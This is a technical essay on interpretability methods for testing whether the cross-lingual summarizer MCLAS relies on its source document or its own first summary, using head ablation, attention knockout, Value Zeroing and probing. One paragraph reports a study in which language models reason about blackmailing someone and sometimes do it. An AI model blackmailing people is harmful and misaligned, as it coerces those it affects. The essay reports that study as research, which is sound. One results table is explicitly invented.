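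After pruning, they again removed single heads, and this time six removals lowered ROUGE significantly. This also suggests that other heads had been compensating for the missing ones before pruning, since individual heads mattered more when there were fewer spare heads.

They also tried to make the heads easier to interpret by replacing the softmax with a function that can give a token exactly zero weight. The heads then looked more specialized, and nine of them mattered individually. But pruning could remove 43 of the 64 heads, more than before, so a cleaner attention map didn't show that a head was necessary.

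Training the same model again from a different random start produced almost the same ROUGE-1 score, 38.81, but no location head. According to an earlier paper by the same group, *Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?* (2019), the second model instead had two heads that favored verbs, and the first had none. Despite their similar overall scores, the two models' ROUGE scores for the same article differed by eight points on average.

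*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation for this kind of accident. It analyzes a single attention layer that has to find the one informative token among noise. At first, all the heads learn the same general pattern. They specialize only later, one after another, and small random differences at the start of training or in the order of the examples determine which head learns what. Some heads never specialize and remain redundant. This layer is far simpler than a summarizer, but its behavior fits what Michel and colleagues observed in a small German-to-English translator. In the first epochs (passes through the training data), BLEU fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, as if all were equally useful. From about the tenth epoch, Michel and colleagues could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep at least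 85% of the score.

The numbers 23 and 28 in the MCLAS study may therefore partly reflect the random start of training. Any test of the labels should include several training runs.

### Whether languages and tasks share heads

The MCLAS study gave each cross-attention head exactly one label, which also assumes that translation and summarization rely on different heads, at least in cross-attention. Research on multilingual translation gives some idea of how much specialization to expect.

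In *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?*, Kim, Besacier and colleagues (2021) examined a model that translates French, German, Italian, Spanish and Korean into English. The model has 96 encoder heads and 48 cross-attention heads. They tested it on talks available in all five languages with the same English reference, so the BLEU scores were directly comparable across languages.

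The heads were ranked by removing them one at a time, each time testing every remaining head and choosing the one whose removal lowered BLEU least. For 48 cross-attention heads, this means translating the development set 48 + 47 + … + 1 = 1,176 times per language. Unlike removing each head on its own, this method measures a head's importance given the heads already removed.

The important heads were mostly the same for all five languages, and removing about 30% of the heads caused almost no loss. Pruning with a ranking made for one language did not work significantly better than pruning with a ranking made for all five. A few heads did differ in importance between languages. One cross-attention head ranked as least important for Korean but quite important for the other four languages. Removing it alone raised BLEU for Korean by 0.03 and lowered it by up to 0.5 for the others. One encoder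 head was very important for Korean but hardly mattered for Spanish.

The heads could be shared because all the output was in English. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* studied all 56 translation directions among eight languages in decoder-only models and found that some heads ranked among the 20 most influential in every direction. This makes the common target language less likely to be the full explanation.

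Sharing heads between languages still isn't the same as sharing them between tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested task-sharing on six tasks, from addition to science questions, in five language models. For each task, they found the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that were among the most important 10% on at least half the examples. They removed these components and measured accuracy on the same task and on the others. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after removing the components for task $B$, the specificity gap for $A$ is

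$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

A large gap means that a task depends more on its own components than on those of other tasks. The average gap was only 0.7 percentage points with one method of choosing components and 5.4 with another. Removing individual neurons instead gave an average gap of between 26 and 30 points. The low figures remained low with mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

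For most tasks, removing the task's own components did more damage than removing random components of the same number and type. This comparison is a common way to confirm that a set of heads matters for a task. But the same components often mattered just as much for unrelated tasks, so passing this test doesn't show that a label is right. The result is weaker evidence about attention heads than about whole layers, because feed-forward blocks made up much of each set. In one model, 17 components belonged to the sets for all six tasks, but only three of them were heads, one of which was an attention sink.

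Studies that examine only attention heads have found both specialized and general ones. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five heads was enough to damage one ability, such as mathematics or code, while leaving general language ability largely intact. But the researchers had first filtered out "universal heads" that affected several tasks, so their result shows that specialized heads exist but doesn't show that important heads are usually specialized.

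*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) used a sentiment dataset to find the attention heads involved in recognizing a task from examples in the prompt. In Llama models, removing the top 3% of these heads brought accuracy close to zero on three other datasets, two of which ask whether one sentence follows from another. The heads involved in learning how inputs map to answers differed much more between datasets.

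*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) likewise found that when translation uses neighboring sentences as context, some heads are tied to one phenomenon and others help with several phenomena and languages. In *MULTATTNATTRIB*, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied heads that locate evidence in long documents containing text and images. Most of these heads worked for both text and images, but the highest-ranked ones were specific to one or the other.

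So some of the 28 summarization heads may well contribute to translation too, and a fair test has to allow for that.

### Why an unchanged score is hard to interpret

If removing a head doesn't change the output, the head may be useless, or the model may have a substitute for it. Suppose the correct word's score is 4 points above its nearest rival's, and heads A and B each add 3 points to that lead. Removing either head alone cuts the lead to 1 and leaves the output unchanged, so testing the heads one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Removing both puts the correct word 2 points behind.

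In this example, the other components do exactly what they did before. Later layers can also react to the removal, which researchers call self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing two numbers. One is the change in the head's direct effect on the score of the correct next word, which bypasses later components. The other is the change in that word's final score, or logit:

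$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 directly and its removal lowers the final score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda replaced individual heads in several families of language models, in some cases testing them on a million tokens. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model partly compensated for the loss on average, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the model overcompensated and predicted the correct word more strongly without the head.

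Part of the effect is simple arithmetic. Before computing the scores, these models divide the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to its length. Taking out a head usually shortens the vector, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains gets larger:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

With a logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and $S/S' = 1.02$, the change is 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% rescaling offsets more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they warn against treating the figure as precise. Zero ablation can distort the scale most. For one head they examined closely, it shrank the normalization factor on every token tested, compared with about 91% of tokens for resample ablation.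 They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization factor fixed.

Another part comes from components that offset each other. Suppose a head adds 1 to a word's score, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score drops by only 0.3.

Heads can also compensate when other heads are removed, which is called self-repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports this in a task where a language model has to complete a sentence with the right name. When the heads that normally copy the name were disabled, backup heads attended to it more and started copying it, and "negative" heads, which usually lower the name's score, attended to it less. Two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

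In *The Hydra Effect*, one attention layer compensated for the loss of another even in language models trained without dropout. Dropout may contribute to such compensation, because it randomly sets some of a network's values to zero during training and so rewards having backups. Bai and colleagues trained MCLAS with 10% dropout, so we should expect some compensation there too.

Removing heads in groups reduces the problem, since a group can include both a head and its backups. Measuring each head's direct effect helps with the cases that remain. When removing a head changes nothing, the head is probably unimportant for that word if it also has no direct effect, but it probably has a substitute if its direct effect is large.

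### A removal test for the MCLAS labels

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) provides a good model for the test. It looked for heads that specialize in country names in Mistral-7B, a language model with about 1,000 heads. Reversing the sign of the output of eight such heads clearly harmed the model's answers to questions about countries and did less harm to its other answers. Doing the same to eight heads chosen by a simpler method harmed both equally, and doing it to ten random sets with the same number of heads in each layer made no significant difference. The design therefore compares a labeled set with random sets, and damage to the labeled ability with damage to other abilities.

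For MCLAS, experimenters would first have to label the heads by a stated rule, using documents kept out of the test. Tran and colleagues have a useful check for heads that seem to find important content. They replace the relevant passage with equally long text from another document and see whether the head's attention to that place drops. A head that always attends to the opening sentences would fail this check, even if its attention map looks good.

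Random sets are harder to match in MCLAS than in Mistral. Every cross-attention head is labeled either summarization or translation, so there are no neutral heads to use as controls, and because 28 of the 48 are summarization heads, there are not 28 others to compare them with. A practical solution is to remove only the clearest examples of each label, perhaps 12 heads, and to draw the random sets from all heads of the same attention type, with the same number per layer. The attention type should match because removing cross-attention heads may do more damage than removing self-attention heads, as it did in the translators. Ten random sets would also be too few. If a label were meaningless, the labeled set would still do more damage than all ten about one time in 11. With 99 sets, the chance would be one in 100.

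Every run should use the same first summary and disable the heads only after the separator. The heads' outputs should be replaced with their outputs from second summaries of other documents.

The second summary then needs two scores. Faithfulness is the share of names, numbers and other checkable facts in the first summary that the second translates correctly. Coverage should count only important facts from the document that are missing from the first summary, such as the name Zhengzhou in the traffic accident example. If it counted every important fact, an accurate translation of a good first summary would automatically score well. Facts missing from the first summary may be rare in the second summaries, which would leave little room for the coverage score to fall. Experimenters could avoid this by supplying first summaries with one important fact left out, and by recording the probability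 of the missing word as well as whether it appears.

These invented results would support the labels:

| Heads replaced after the separator | Faithfulness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 40% |
| 12 translation heads (self-attention) | 60% | 38% |
| 12 random self-attention heads | 84% | 37% |
| 12 summarization heads (cross-attention) | 88% | 15% |
| 12 random cross-attention heads | 86% | 33% |

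Compared with removing random sets of heads, removing the translation heads lowers faithfulness by 24 points without lowering coverage, while removing the summarization heads lowers coverage by 18 points without lowering faithfulness.

If removing summarization heads instead lowered faithfulness, the decoder would be using the document to help it translate, for instance to choose between two senses of a word. If removing translation heads lowered coverage, those heads would probably be retrieving document content stored in the states of the first summary. Blocking individual attention links or using path patching, which changes only what one component passes to another, could then narrow down the route the information takes. If removing either group affected both scores about equally, the heads would be general-purpose, and the labels would describe only where the heads attend.

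If the scores stay the same after every removal, the experimenters should remove larger groups of heads before concluding anything. If coverage still didn't fall when they replaced all 48 cross-attention heads after the separator, it would be hard to argue that the decoder summarizes the document again while writing the second summary.

The 20 cross-attention heads that seem to attend to nothing during the second summary need a separate test. If they put their weight on an attention sink, replacing their output with zeros after the separator should make little difference. If they supply general information about the story's topic, replacing their output with zeros or with an average from other documents should make the second summary worse. In that case, replacing each head's output with its own average over the same second summary should be harmless, because that average would keep the topic.

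## Editing the source or the first output to see which one the second output follows

An experimenter can test which source the second summary follows by changing one source, holding the other fixed and checking whether the summary changes. Removing heads doesn't show which source their information came from.

The basic tool is a forced prefix. A decoder normally continues its own output, but it calculates next-word probabilities the same way for any preceding text. An experimenter can therefore supply the first summary and the separator, and let MCLAS write only the second summary. The supplied summary might be the decoder's own with one fact changed, or a summary of a different document.

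### Which paths each intervention cuts

Document content can reach the second summary through the words of the first summary (the word path), through the decoder's states at those words (the state path), or through cross-attention while the decoder generates the second summary (the late path). No single intervention separates all three paths.

| Intervention in MCLAS | Word path | State path | Late path |
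|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the first summary, keep the document | Carries the edit | Open | Open |
| Edit the document, force the old first summary | Cut | Carries the edit | Carries the edit |
| Block cross-attention after the separator | Open | Open | Cut |
| Block cross-attention during a forced first summary | Open | Cut | Open |
| Block self-attention from the second summary to the first | Cut | Cut | Open |

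Editing the first summary can change more than its text. The new words produce new queries, so the decoder may take in a different part of the document at those positions. The state path then changes too, even though the document is the same.

To block attention, experimenters set the scores of chosen links to minus infinity before the softmax. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) introduced this as attention knockout. If $R$ is the set of positions that lose access and $B$ the set of positions they can no longer attend to, the new scores are

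$$\tilde{s}_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } i \in R \text{ and } j \in B \\ s_{ij} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The blocked links get zero weight, and the softmax redistributes the weight they would have had among the rest. If a head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first raises the others to 0.6 and 0.4. Blocking the first token therefore removes one input and doubles the weights on the other two, and either change could affect the output.

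Blocking the whole document in MCLAS's cross-attention would leave the softmax with no tokens to distribute weight over. Experimenters would have to replace the cross-attention output with zeros or an average, which brings back the problems of choosing a replacement for a removed head.

A block can also be too narrow. In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) gave the audio language model Qwen2-Audio recordings along with text that misdescribed them, such as a statement that a female speaker was male. In a multiple-choice test, the model followed the text 98% of the time, and the rate was still 98% when the answer position was blocked from attending to the false statement in all 32 layers. When the model answered freely, blocking every generated token from attending to the statement in layers 10 to 21 cut the rate from 100% to 38%.

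Banerjee and colleagues conclude that tokens in between pass the false statement on. The two tests also differed in answer format, so the comparison doesn't prove this, but the risk applies to MCLAS. If an experimenter blocks only the current position from attending to the first summary, earlier words of the second summary may already carry information from it. The separator could also pass information on, because it comes after the whole first summary and can attend to all of it. Bai and colleagues noticed that some self-attention heads attend to the separator, which they interpreted as a check on which language to write. A proper block would therefore have to cover the separator and every position after it.

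The route may also depend on the task. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct or Mediated?*, blocked links in four audio language models, five layers at a time. Transcription depended on direct links from the answer to the audio. Question answering depended more on links from the prompt to the audio and from the answer to the prompt, which suggests that the prompt positions gather the relevant information first. MCLAS might likewise get document content by one route during the first summary and another during the second.

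Blocking attention only in certain layers can isolate the word path. *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024) blocks attention to the instructions from a chosen layer onward to find out by which layer the model no longer needs them. In MCLAS, blocking attention to the first summary from the second layer onward would leave only the eight first-layer heads connected to it, and these can carry its words but no document content. If the second summary stayed the same, it would need nothing from the first beyond its words. A worse summary would be harder to interpret, because the decoder might need the same words again in later layers.

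Blocking attention can even improve an output. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026), when a video didn't match its soundtrack, stopping the generated words from attending to the video in deeper layers improved the model's description of the sound. Blocking attention to a faulty first summary could likewise improve the second. Experimenters should therefore check which facts change as well as whether the score drops.

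### Speech translation with a corrupted transcript

The closest test of the question about MCLAS comes from speech translation. Romero-Díaz and colleagues studied a model that writes an English transcript and then a translation, with the speech still available. To build it, they added 500 speech units to the vocabulary of SalamandraTA, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, and converted each recording into 25 of these units per second. The model translates into six European languages.

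As a control, they had the same model translate its transcript without the speech, which they call a self-cascade. Because both modes use the same parameters, a systematic difference between them should come from access to the speech. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) shows why it matters to use the same model. On commonsense questions, agreement between the speech model Ultravox and a pipeline was 0.65 (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement). It rose to 0.78 when the pipeline used the same underlying language model as Ultravox. Much of the apparent difference in how the two systems handled speech came from their different language models.

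Romero-Díaz and colleagues trained three versions:

- **Base** always saw translation examples with a transcript first.
- **Dual** saw that format in 25% of the examples and went straight from speech to translation in the other 75%.
- **Noisy** saw corrupted transcripts in 25% of the examples. Training didn't reward the model for reproducing the corrupted text.

They first measured how much the speech contributed to the translation, using Value Zeroing. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced the method, which works on one layer at a time. To find how much position $i$ takes from token $j$, it

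1. runs the layer normally and records the output $\tilde{x}_i$;
2. replaces token $j$'s value vector with zeros in every head, while leaving all queries and keys alone, so that the attention weights stay the same;
3. runs the rest of the layer again, including the feed-forward network, to get a new output $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$;
4. takes the cosine distance between the two outputs, $C_{ij} = 1 - \cos(\tilde{x}_i, \tilde{x}_i^{\neg j})$.

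Deleting the token would also change the queries and keys, and therefore how much attention the other tokens get. Value Zeroing avoids this. In tests on BERT in which one word determines the correct form of a hidden word, Value Zeroing identified the decisive word better than the other methods did, while raw attention weights did worse than random scores.

In a small example without normalization or the feed-forward network, a position starts with the vector (1, 0) and gives a transcript token and a speech token a weight of 0.5 each. Their values are (0, 2) and (0.4, 0), so the output is (1.2, 1). Zeroing the transcript token changes the output to (1.2, 0), at a cosine distance of 0.232 from the original. Zeroing the speech token changes it to (1, 1), at a distance of 0.004. The speech token's contribution is a fifth as long as the transcript token's but gets less than 2% of the combined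 score. This is because cosine distance measures only changes in direction and shrinks roughly with the square of the angle, so small contributions get scores close to zero.

Romero-Díaz and colleagues added up the scores for all speech tokens, all transcript tokens and all translation tokens written so far, and normalized them so the contributions sum to 1. On average across layers, the speech contributed 0.0228 in Base, 0.035 in Dual and 0.051 in Noisy. Most of the increase came in the middle and later layers.

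The figure of 0.0228 can't be read as 2.28% of the information coming from the speech, because adding up cosine distances for separate tokens understates a source whose content is spread thinly. If 100 speech tokens (four seconds) each shift the output slightly in the same direction, their separate distances add up to only about a hundredth of the distance from zeroing them all at once. A transcript of the same four seconds has far fewer tokens, so its contribution is understated less. The comparison between the three versions is more reliable because they all process the same kind of speech tokens. The score also covers only what the translation takes directly from the speech, so any speech content already stored at the transcript's positions counts toward the transcript.

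In the second test, Romero-Díaz and colleagues edited correct transcripts of test recordings by replacing one continuous stretch with unrelated words, keeping the length and grammar. One sentence about the Moon began "The crust is about 70 km thick", and the corrupted version began "The sun shines about 70 km thick". They varied the share of replaced words from 2.5% to 30% and scored the translations with xCOMET, a neural model that predicts human quality ratings.

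Base got worse at almost the same rate with the speech as without it. The state path and the late path were both open with the speech and closed without it, so together they did little to correct the transcript. Dual lost slightly less quality. Noisy lost very little even with 30% of the words replaced, so the missing content must have come mostly from the speech. However, Noisy had trained on the same kind of corruption, so it may have learned to use the speech when a phrase looks out of place, and it might not do so for a plausible error.

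The third test used ContraProst, a set of paired recordings that have the same words but need different translations because the emphasis or pauses differ. A pair counts as a success only if each translation matches its own reference better than the other reference, and ties count as half. The table gives ContraProst averages for German and Spanish, and xCOMET scores on ordinary recordings for all six languages.

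| Version | Speech contribution | Prosody, transcript only | Prosody, with speech | Quality, transcript only | Quality, with speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.0228 | 15.33 | 16.62 | 87.03 | 86.72 |
| Dual | 0.035 | 15.37 | 16.67 | 89.01 | 89.02 |
| Noisy | 0.051 | 15.42 | 17.65 | 87.47 | 87.84 |

Access to the speech raised Base's prosody score by only 1.3 points and didn't improve its ordinary translations. The prosody gain was 2.2 points in Noisy. It was also 1.3 points in Dual, even though Dual's speech contribution was about 50% larger than Base's. A higher Value Zeroing score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model uses its input better.

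So Base behaved almost like a cascade even though it had access to both sources. The same could easily be true of MCLAS. Both models were trained with correct references as the first output, which did little to teach them to check that output against the source. This is especially true of MCLAS, because its reference second summaries were machine translations of the first. Training MCLAS on corrupted first summaries might make it use the document more, as similar training did with speech.

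SalamandraTA's numbers don't apply to MCLAS because SalamandraTA is a decoder-only model, in which the speech, transcript and translation share one softmax, while MCLAS processes the document and the first summary in separate steps. Value Zeroing could still compare the two, since it measures the output of the whole layer, but the tests that established the method all used encoder models.

The tasks also differ in two ways that could make MCLAS less like a cascade than Base. A transcript contains nearly all the words of a recording, but a summary leaves out most of a document, so the document has more to add to the second output. The document is also written text, which MCLAS's pretrained encoder should handle more easily than SalamandraTA handles its newly added speech units.

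### Correcting the intermediate text

Two studies from 2026 edit the intermediate text in translation by correcting it. There seems to be no equivalent for cross-lingual summaries.

Dong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Transcribe, Translate, and Optimize*, kept the speech the same and replaced Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's transcripts, in which about 7% of the words were wrong, with correct ones. This raised the model's average BLEU score over four target languages from 32.60 to 35.15. The direct hypothesis is therefore false for this model, since changing only the first output changed the second. We can't tell whether the speech also mattered, because Dong and colleagues didn't edit it.

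They also trained a version by reinforcement learning, rewarding the translations it produced after its own, sometimes faulty, transcripts. Correct transcripts helped this version slightly more, raising its score from 33.42 to 36.19, so training on its own errors doesn't seem to have made it rely less on the transcript and more on the speech.

In *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, Bao and Carpuat (2026) studied two models that write out their reasoning before they translate. A third model flagged errors in the reasoning. Bao and Carpuat then edited the reasoning, gave it back to the translating model and checked whether the problem was gone. Deleting a flagged error, or adding a phrase such as "I'm not sure", resolved fewer than 7% of the problems in Qwen3-8B but 41% to 60% in Ministral-3-8B. Replacing all the reasoning with a version written from the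 reference translation resolved 72% to 84% in Qwen3-8B and 83% to 88% in Ministral-3-8B, but this comes close to giving the model the answer.

They take the low figures as a sign that Qwen3-8B doesn't depend strongly on individual steps of its reasoning. Two other explanations are possible. Its reasoning averaged 39 sentences, twice as many as Ministral's, so a deleted decision may have survived elsewhere in the text. Some of the flagged errors also weren't errors. For Spanish, human annotators confirmed only half of those flagged in Qwen3-8B's reasoning. Mistaken flags can't explain the result for Urdu, where annotators confirmed 93% and small edits still resolved under 1%. Two models of the same size responded very differently to the same edits, so we can't infer from the design of MCLAS alone how closely it follows its first summary.

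### Sorting words by the input they need

An overall score can hide the fact that different words depend on different sources. Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, classified the individual words of English news summaries by removing the source. They used BART, an encoder-decoder model, and had it predict each next word in several ways:

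- the original language model, with only the summary so far;
- the model fine-tuned for summarization, also with only the summary so far;
- the fine-tuned model with part of the article;
- the fine-tuned model with the whole article.

They compared two predictions $P$ and $Q$ by adding up the differences in probability over the vocabulary:

$$D(P,Q) = \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The result is 0 for identical predictions and 2 for predictions with no word in common. Each word's position on a map depends on two distances, one between the original language model and the full summarizer, and the other between the summarizer without an article and the full summarizer. The table shows the map's main regions for XSum, a set of very short summaries of BBC stories.

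| Which prediction without the article is close to the full one | Share of words | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 17.6% | The word follows from the text so far |
| Neither | 69.6% | The word needs the article |
| Only the original language model's | 2.5% | Probably memorized in pretraining |
| Only the fine-tuned model's | 2.1% | Probably memorized from training summaries |

The other 8% or so fell between the regions. About half of the words in the first group were prepositions, determiners and the like, but some were names. After "Sadiq", the model predicted "Khan" with a probability of 0.99, even with no article as input.

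In the same summary, the model did need the article to predict "Cameron". After "David", the probability of "Cameron" was 0.01 without the article and 0.99 with it. Showing the model only the word "minister" raised the probability to 0.90. But hiding "minister" in the full article left it at 0.99, because other words supplied the same information. If part of the input reproduces the full prediction, Xu and Durrett call that part sufficient but not necessarily necessary.

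Some words depended on two sentences together. In 16.7% of cases on the CNN/Daily Mail dataset and 6.0% on XSum, a pair of sentences gave the model's word a probability at least 0.5 higher than either sentence alone did.

The approach would suit MCLAS well. For each word of the second summary, an experimenter would compare the full prediction with predictions made without the document, without the first summary, and without both. To remove the document completely, the experimenter would also have to withhold it while the decoder processes the forced first summary. Blocking cross-attention only after the separator would still let document content reach the second summary through the decoder states computed during the first.

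| What comes close to the full prediction | Interpretation for that word |
|---|---|
| The second summary so far, with neither source | It follows from the text already written |
| Only the run with the first summary | The first summary is sufficient |
| Only the run with the document | The document is sufficient |
| Either source alone | Both contain the word, and the test can't tell which one the decoder used |
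| Nothing but both sources together | The decoder needs to combine them |

The fourth result would probably be common, because a good first summary agrees with its document. If both give a death toll of 7, removing either one may change nothing. The experimenter has to make them differ to find out which one the decoder follows.

### Are contradictory inputs a fair test?

The disagreement between the document and the first summary is also the main weakness of these experiments, because MCLAS would rarely have seen it during training. Its response might be a reaction to strange input and reveal little about how it normally works. Xu and Durrett accept that the same objection applies to running a summarizer without the article. They reply that if the model still makes nearly the same prediction, the summary text so far is at least enough to produce it, though the full model might arrive at it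 differently.

The problem can also make an important text look unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into language models' reasoning about whether to blackmail someone. Sentences that they wrote or took from other runs changed the blackmail rate very little on average, and about a quarter of the time had no effect on the text around them. Sentences that the model itself had generated at that point had no effect on the surrounding text only 11% of the time, and they changed the blackmail rate much more, in some cases reducing blackmail by 100%.

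If the second output doesn't follow an artificial edit, that is therefore weak evidence that the decoder ignores its first summary. A second output that does follow the edit is more convincing evidence that the decoder uses its first output, as when Base followed its corrupted transcripts even though they were nonsense in places.

It helps to vary the size of the edits and to include a control. Romero-Díaz and colleagues started by corrupting 2.5% of the words and gave the same corrupted transcripts to the self-cascade, so the odd text affected both modes. This control can't show how the model reacts to a contradiction between speech and transcript, because only one mode had access to both. For MCLAS, an experimenter could change a death toll in the first summary from 7 to 8, then to 70 and 700. If the second summary followed the small change but used the document's figure after the large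 ones, the decoder would be using the document mainly when the first summary is implausible.

An experimenter could also take the edits from the decoder itself, by sampling many first summaries of one document and picking two that differ in a single fact. These summaries would be realistic, but their errors would tend to fall where the document is confusing. A decoder that went back to the document could make the same mistake again and appear to have copied it from the first summary.

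Swapping the documents avoids this. In the earlier example with death tolls of 7 and 9, MCLAS would summarize both versions of the story, and the experimenter would pair each first summary with the other document. Each text is natural on its own; only the combination is unusual. Macar and colleagues did something similar with multiple-choice questions. They took reasoning that a model had written after a hint toward a wrong answer and had the model continue it without the hint. The more of the reasoning they transferred, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, although the reasoning never mentioned the hint. A first output can therefore carry information about the source that it doesn't state.

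An ambiguous word can test the cascade hypothesis without any contradiction between the document and the first summary. Suppose the first summary is "Workers closed off the bank after the storm", and it fits two documents, one about a river and the other about a branch of a lender. Chinese has different words for the two kinds of bank. If only the words of the first summary mattered, the decoder would translate "bank" the same way in both cases. If its translation changed with the document, it would be using the document to translate, and switching documents at the separator would show whether the information came by the state path or the late path. A decoder trained on En2ZhSum may well translate "bank" the same way in both cases, because the machine translator that produced its reference summaries did not have the documents as input.

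## Probing hidden states for translation and summarization

A decoder's hidden states may contain information that never appears in its output. In MCLAS, the states at each word of the first summary may hold facts from the document that the summary leaves out. Researchers can look for such facts by probing. They record a model's hidden states, label each one with some property, and, without changing the model, train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the state.

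A probe shows whether a particular piece of information is present at a position, regardless of how it got there, whereas an attention map shows which positions a head attends to. Neither shows whether the model uses that information.

### A toy probe

Suppose we want to know whether MCLAS stores a death toll that it leaves out of its first summary. We take 1,000 Chinese news stories and make two versions of each, one with 7 deaths and one with 9. For both versions, we give the decoder the same Chinese summary, which doesn't mention the toll, and record the decoder's state $h$ at the summary's last word.

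A linear probe turns each state into a probability that the document's toll is 9:

$$P(9 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probe makes as few errors as possible on the states from 800 of the stories. If the states had only two numbers, training might give $w = (2, 0)$ and $b = -1$. For the state (1.5, 3), the bracket in the exponent is then 2 and the probability of 9 is 0.88. For (0.2, 3), the bracket is −0.6 and the probability of 9 is 0.35, so the probe's output is 7. We then test the trained probe on the other 200 stories.

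Both versions of a story have the same summary, so a probe that could detect only the summary's words would be right half the time. An accuracy of 90% would show that content from the document enters the decoder's states even when the summary omits it, which is the first half of the state path. An accuracy of 50% would be less conclusive, because the toll could be at another position or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

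Because ordinary documents don't come in matched pairs, a probe trained on them to name a document's city from the states at district names could just learn to associate Zhengdong with Zhengzhou. It would then score well even if those states contained nothing from the document.

### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by recognizing words. Their main example is a probe for parts of speech, which sorts words into 45 categories. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random category that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because the categories are random, a probe can learn them only by memorizing the category of each word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

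They tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, an older language model.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real task, but it was far better at memorizing. Selectivity can also change how we compare layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may come from states that make the word easier to recognize.

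For the city probe, we could assign each district a random city and train a second probe on those labels. If the second probe did as well as the first, the states might contain only the district's name.

Two papers question the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that it removes ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so a lookup table is the best possible solution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights, so the score depends on the states as well as on the probe's ability to memorize. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents selectivity as a standard check and takes a high value to mean that the states encode the property. Even if they do encode it, the model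 may not use it.

### Removing what the probe found

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing the information and checking whether the model's predictions changed. They first train a linear probe. If its weights are $w$, the part of the state that affects its answer lies along $w$, and they subtract that part:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

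With $w = (3, 4)$ and $h = (5, 5)$, the result is $h' = (0.8, -0.6)$, and $w \cdot h' = 0$. The same information may also lie along other directions, so they train a new probe on the altered states and repeat the process until a probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

They applied this to the last layer of BERT. The last three columns show how often BERT predicted the correct word.

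| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Original | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The probe detected the start of a phrase quite well, but removing that information did no harm. Across six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removal.

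In this test, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so it was right 94% of the time. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing the start-of-phrase information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. So BERT may use phrase boundaries a little when the word is hidden. The random control also becomes less useful as more directions are removed. To remove one grammatical property, they had to take out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random cut accuracy to 12%.

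The same method would complete the toy experiment on MCLAS. We would remove the death toll from the states of the first summary and check whether the decoder became less likely to write the correct number in the second. If the probability stayed the same, the decoder probably wouldn't be getting the toll from those states, even though they had contained it.

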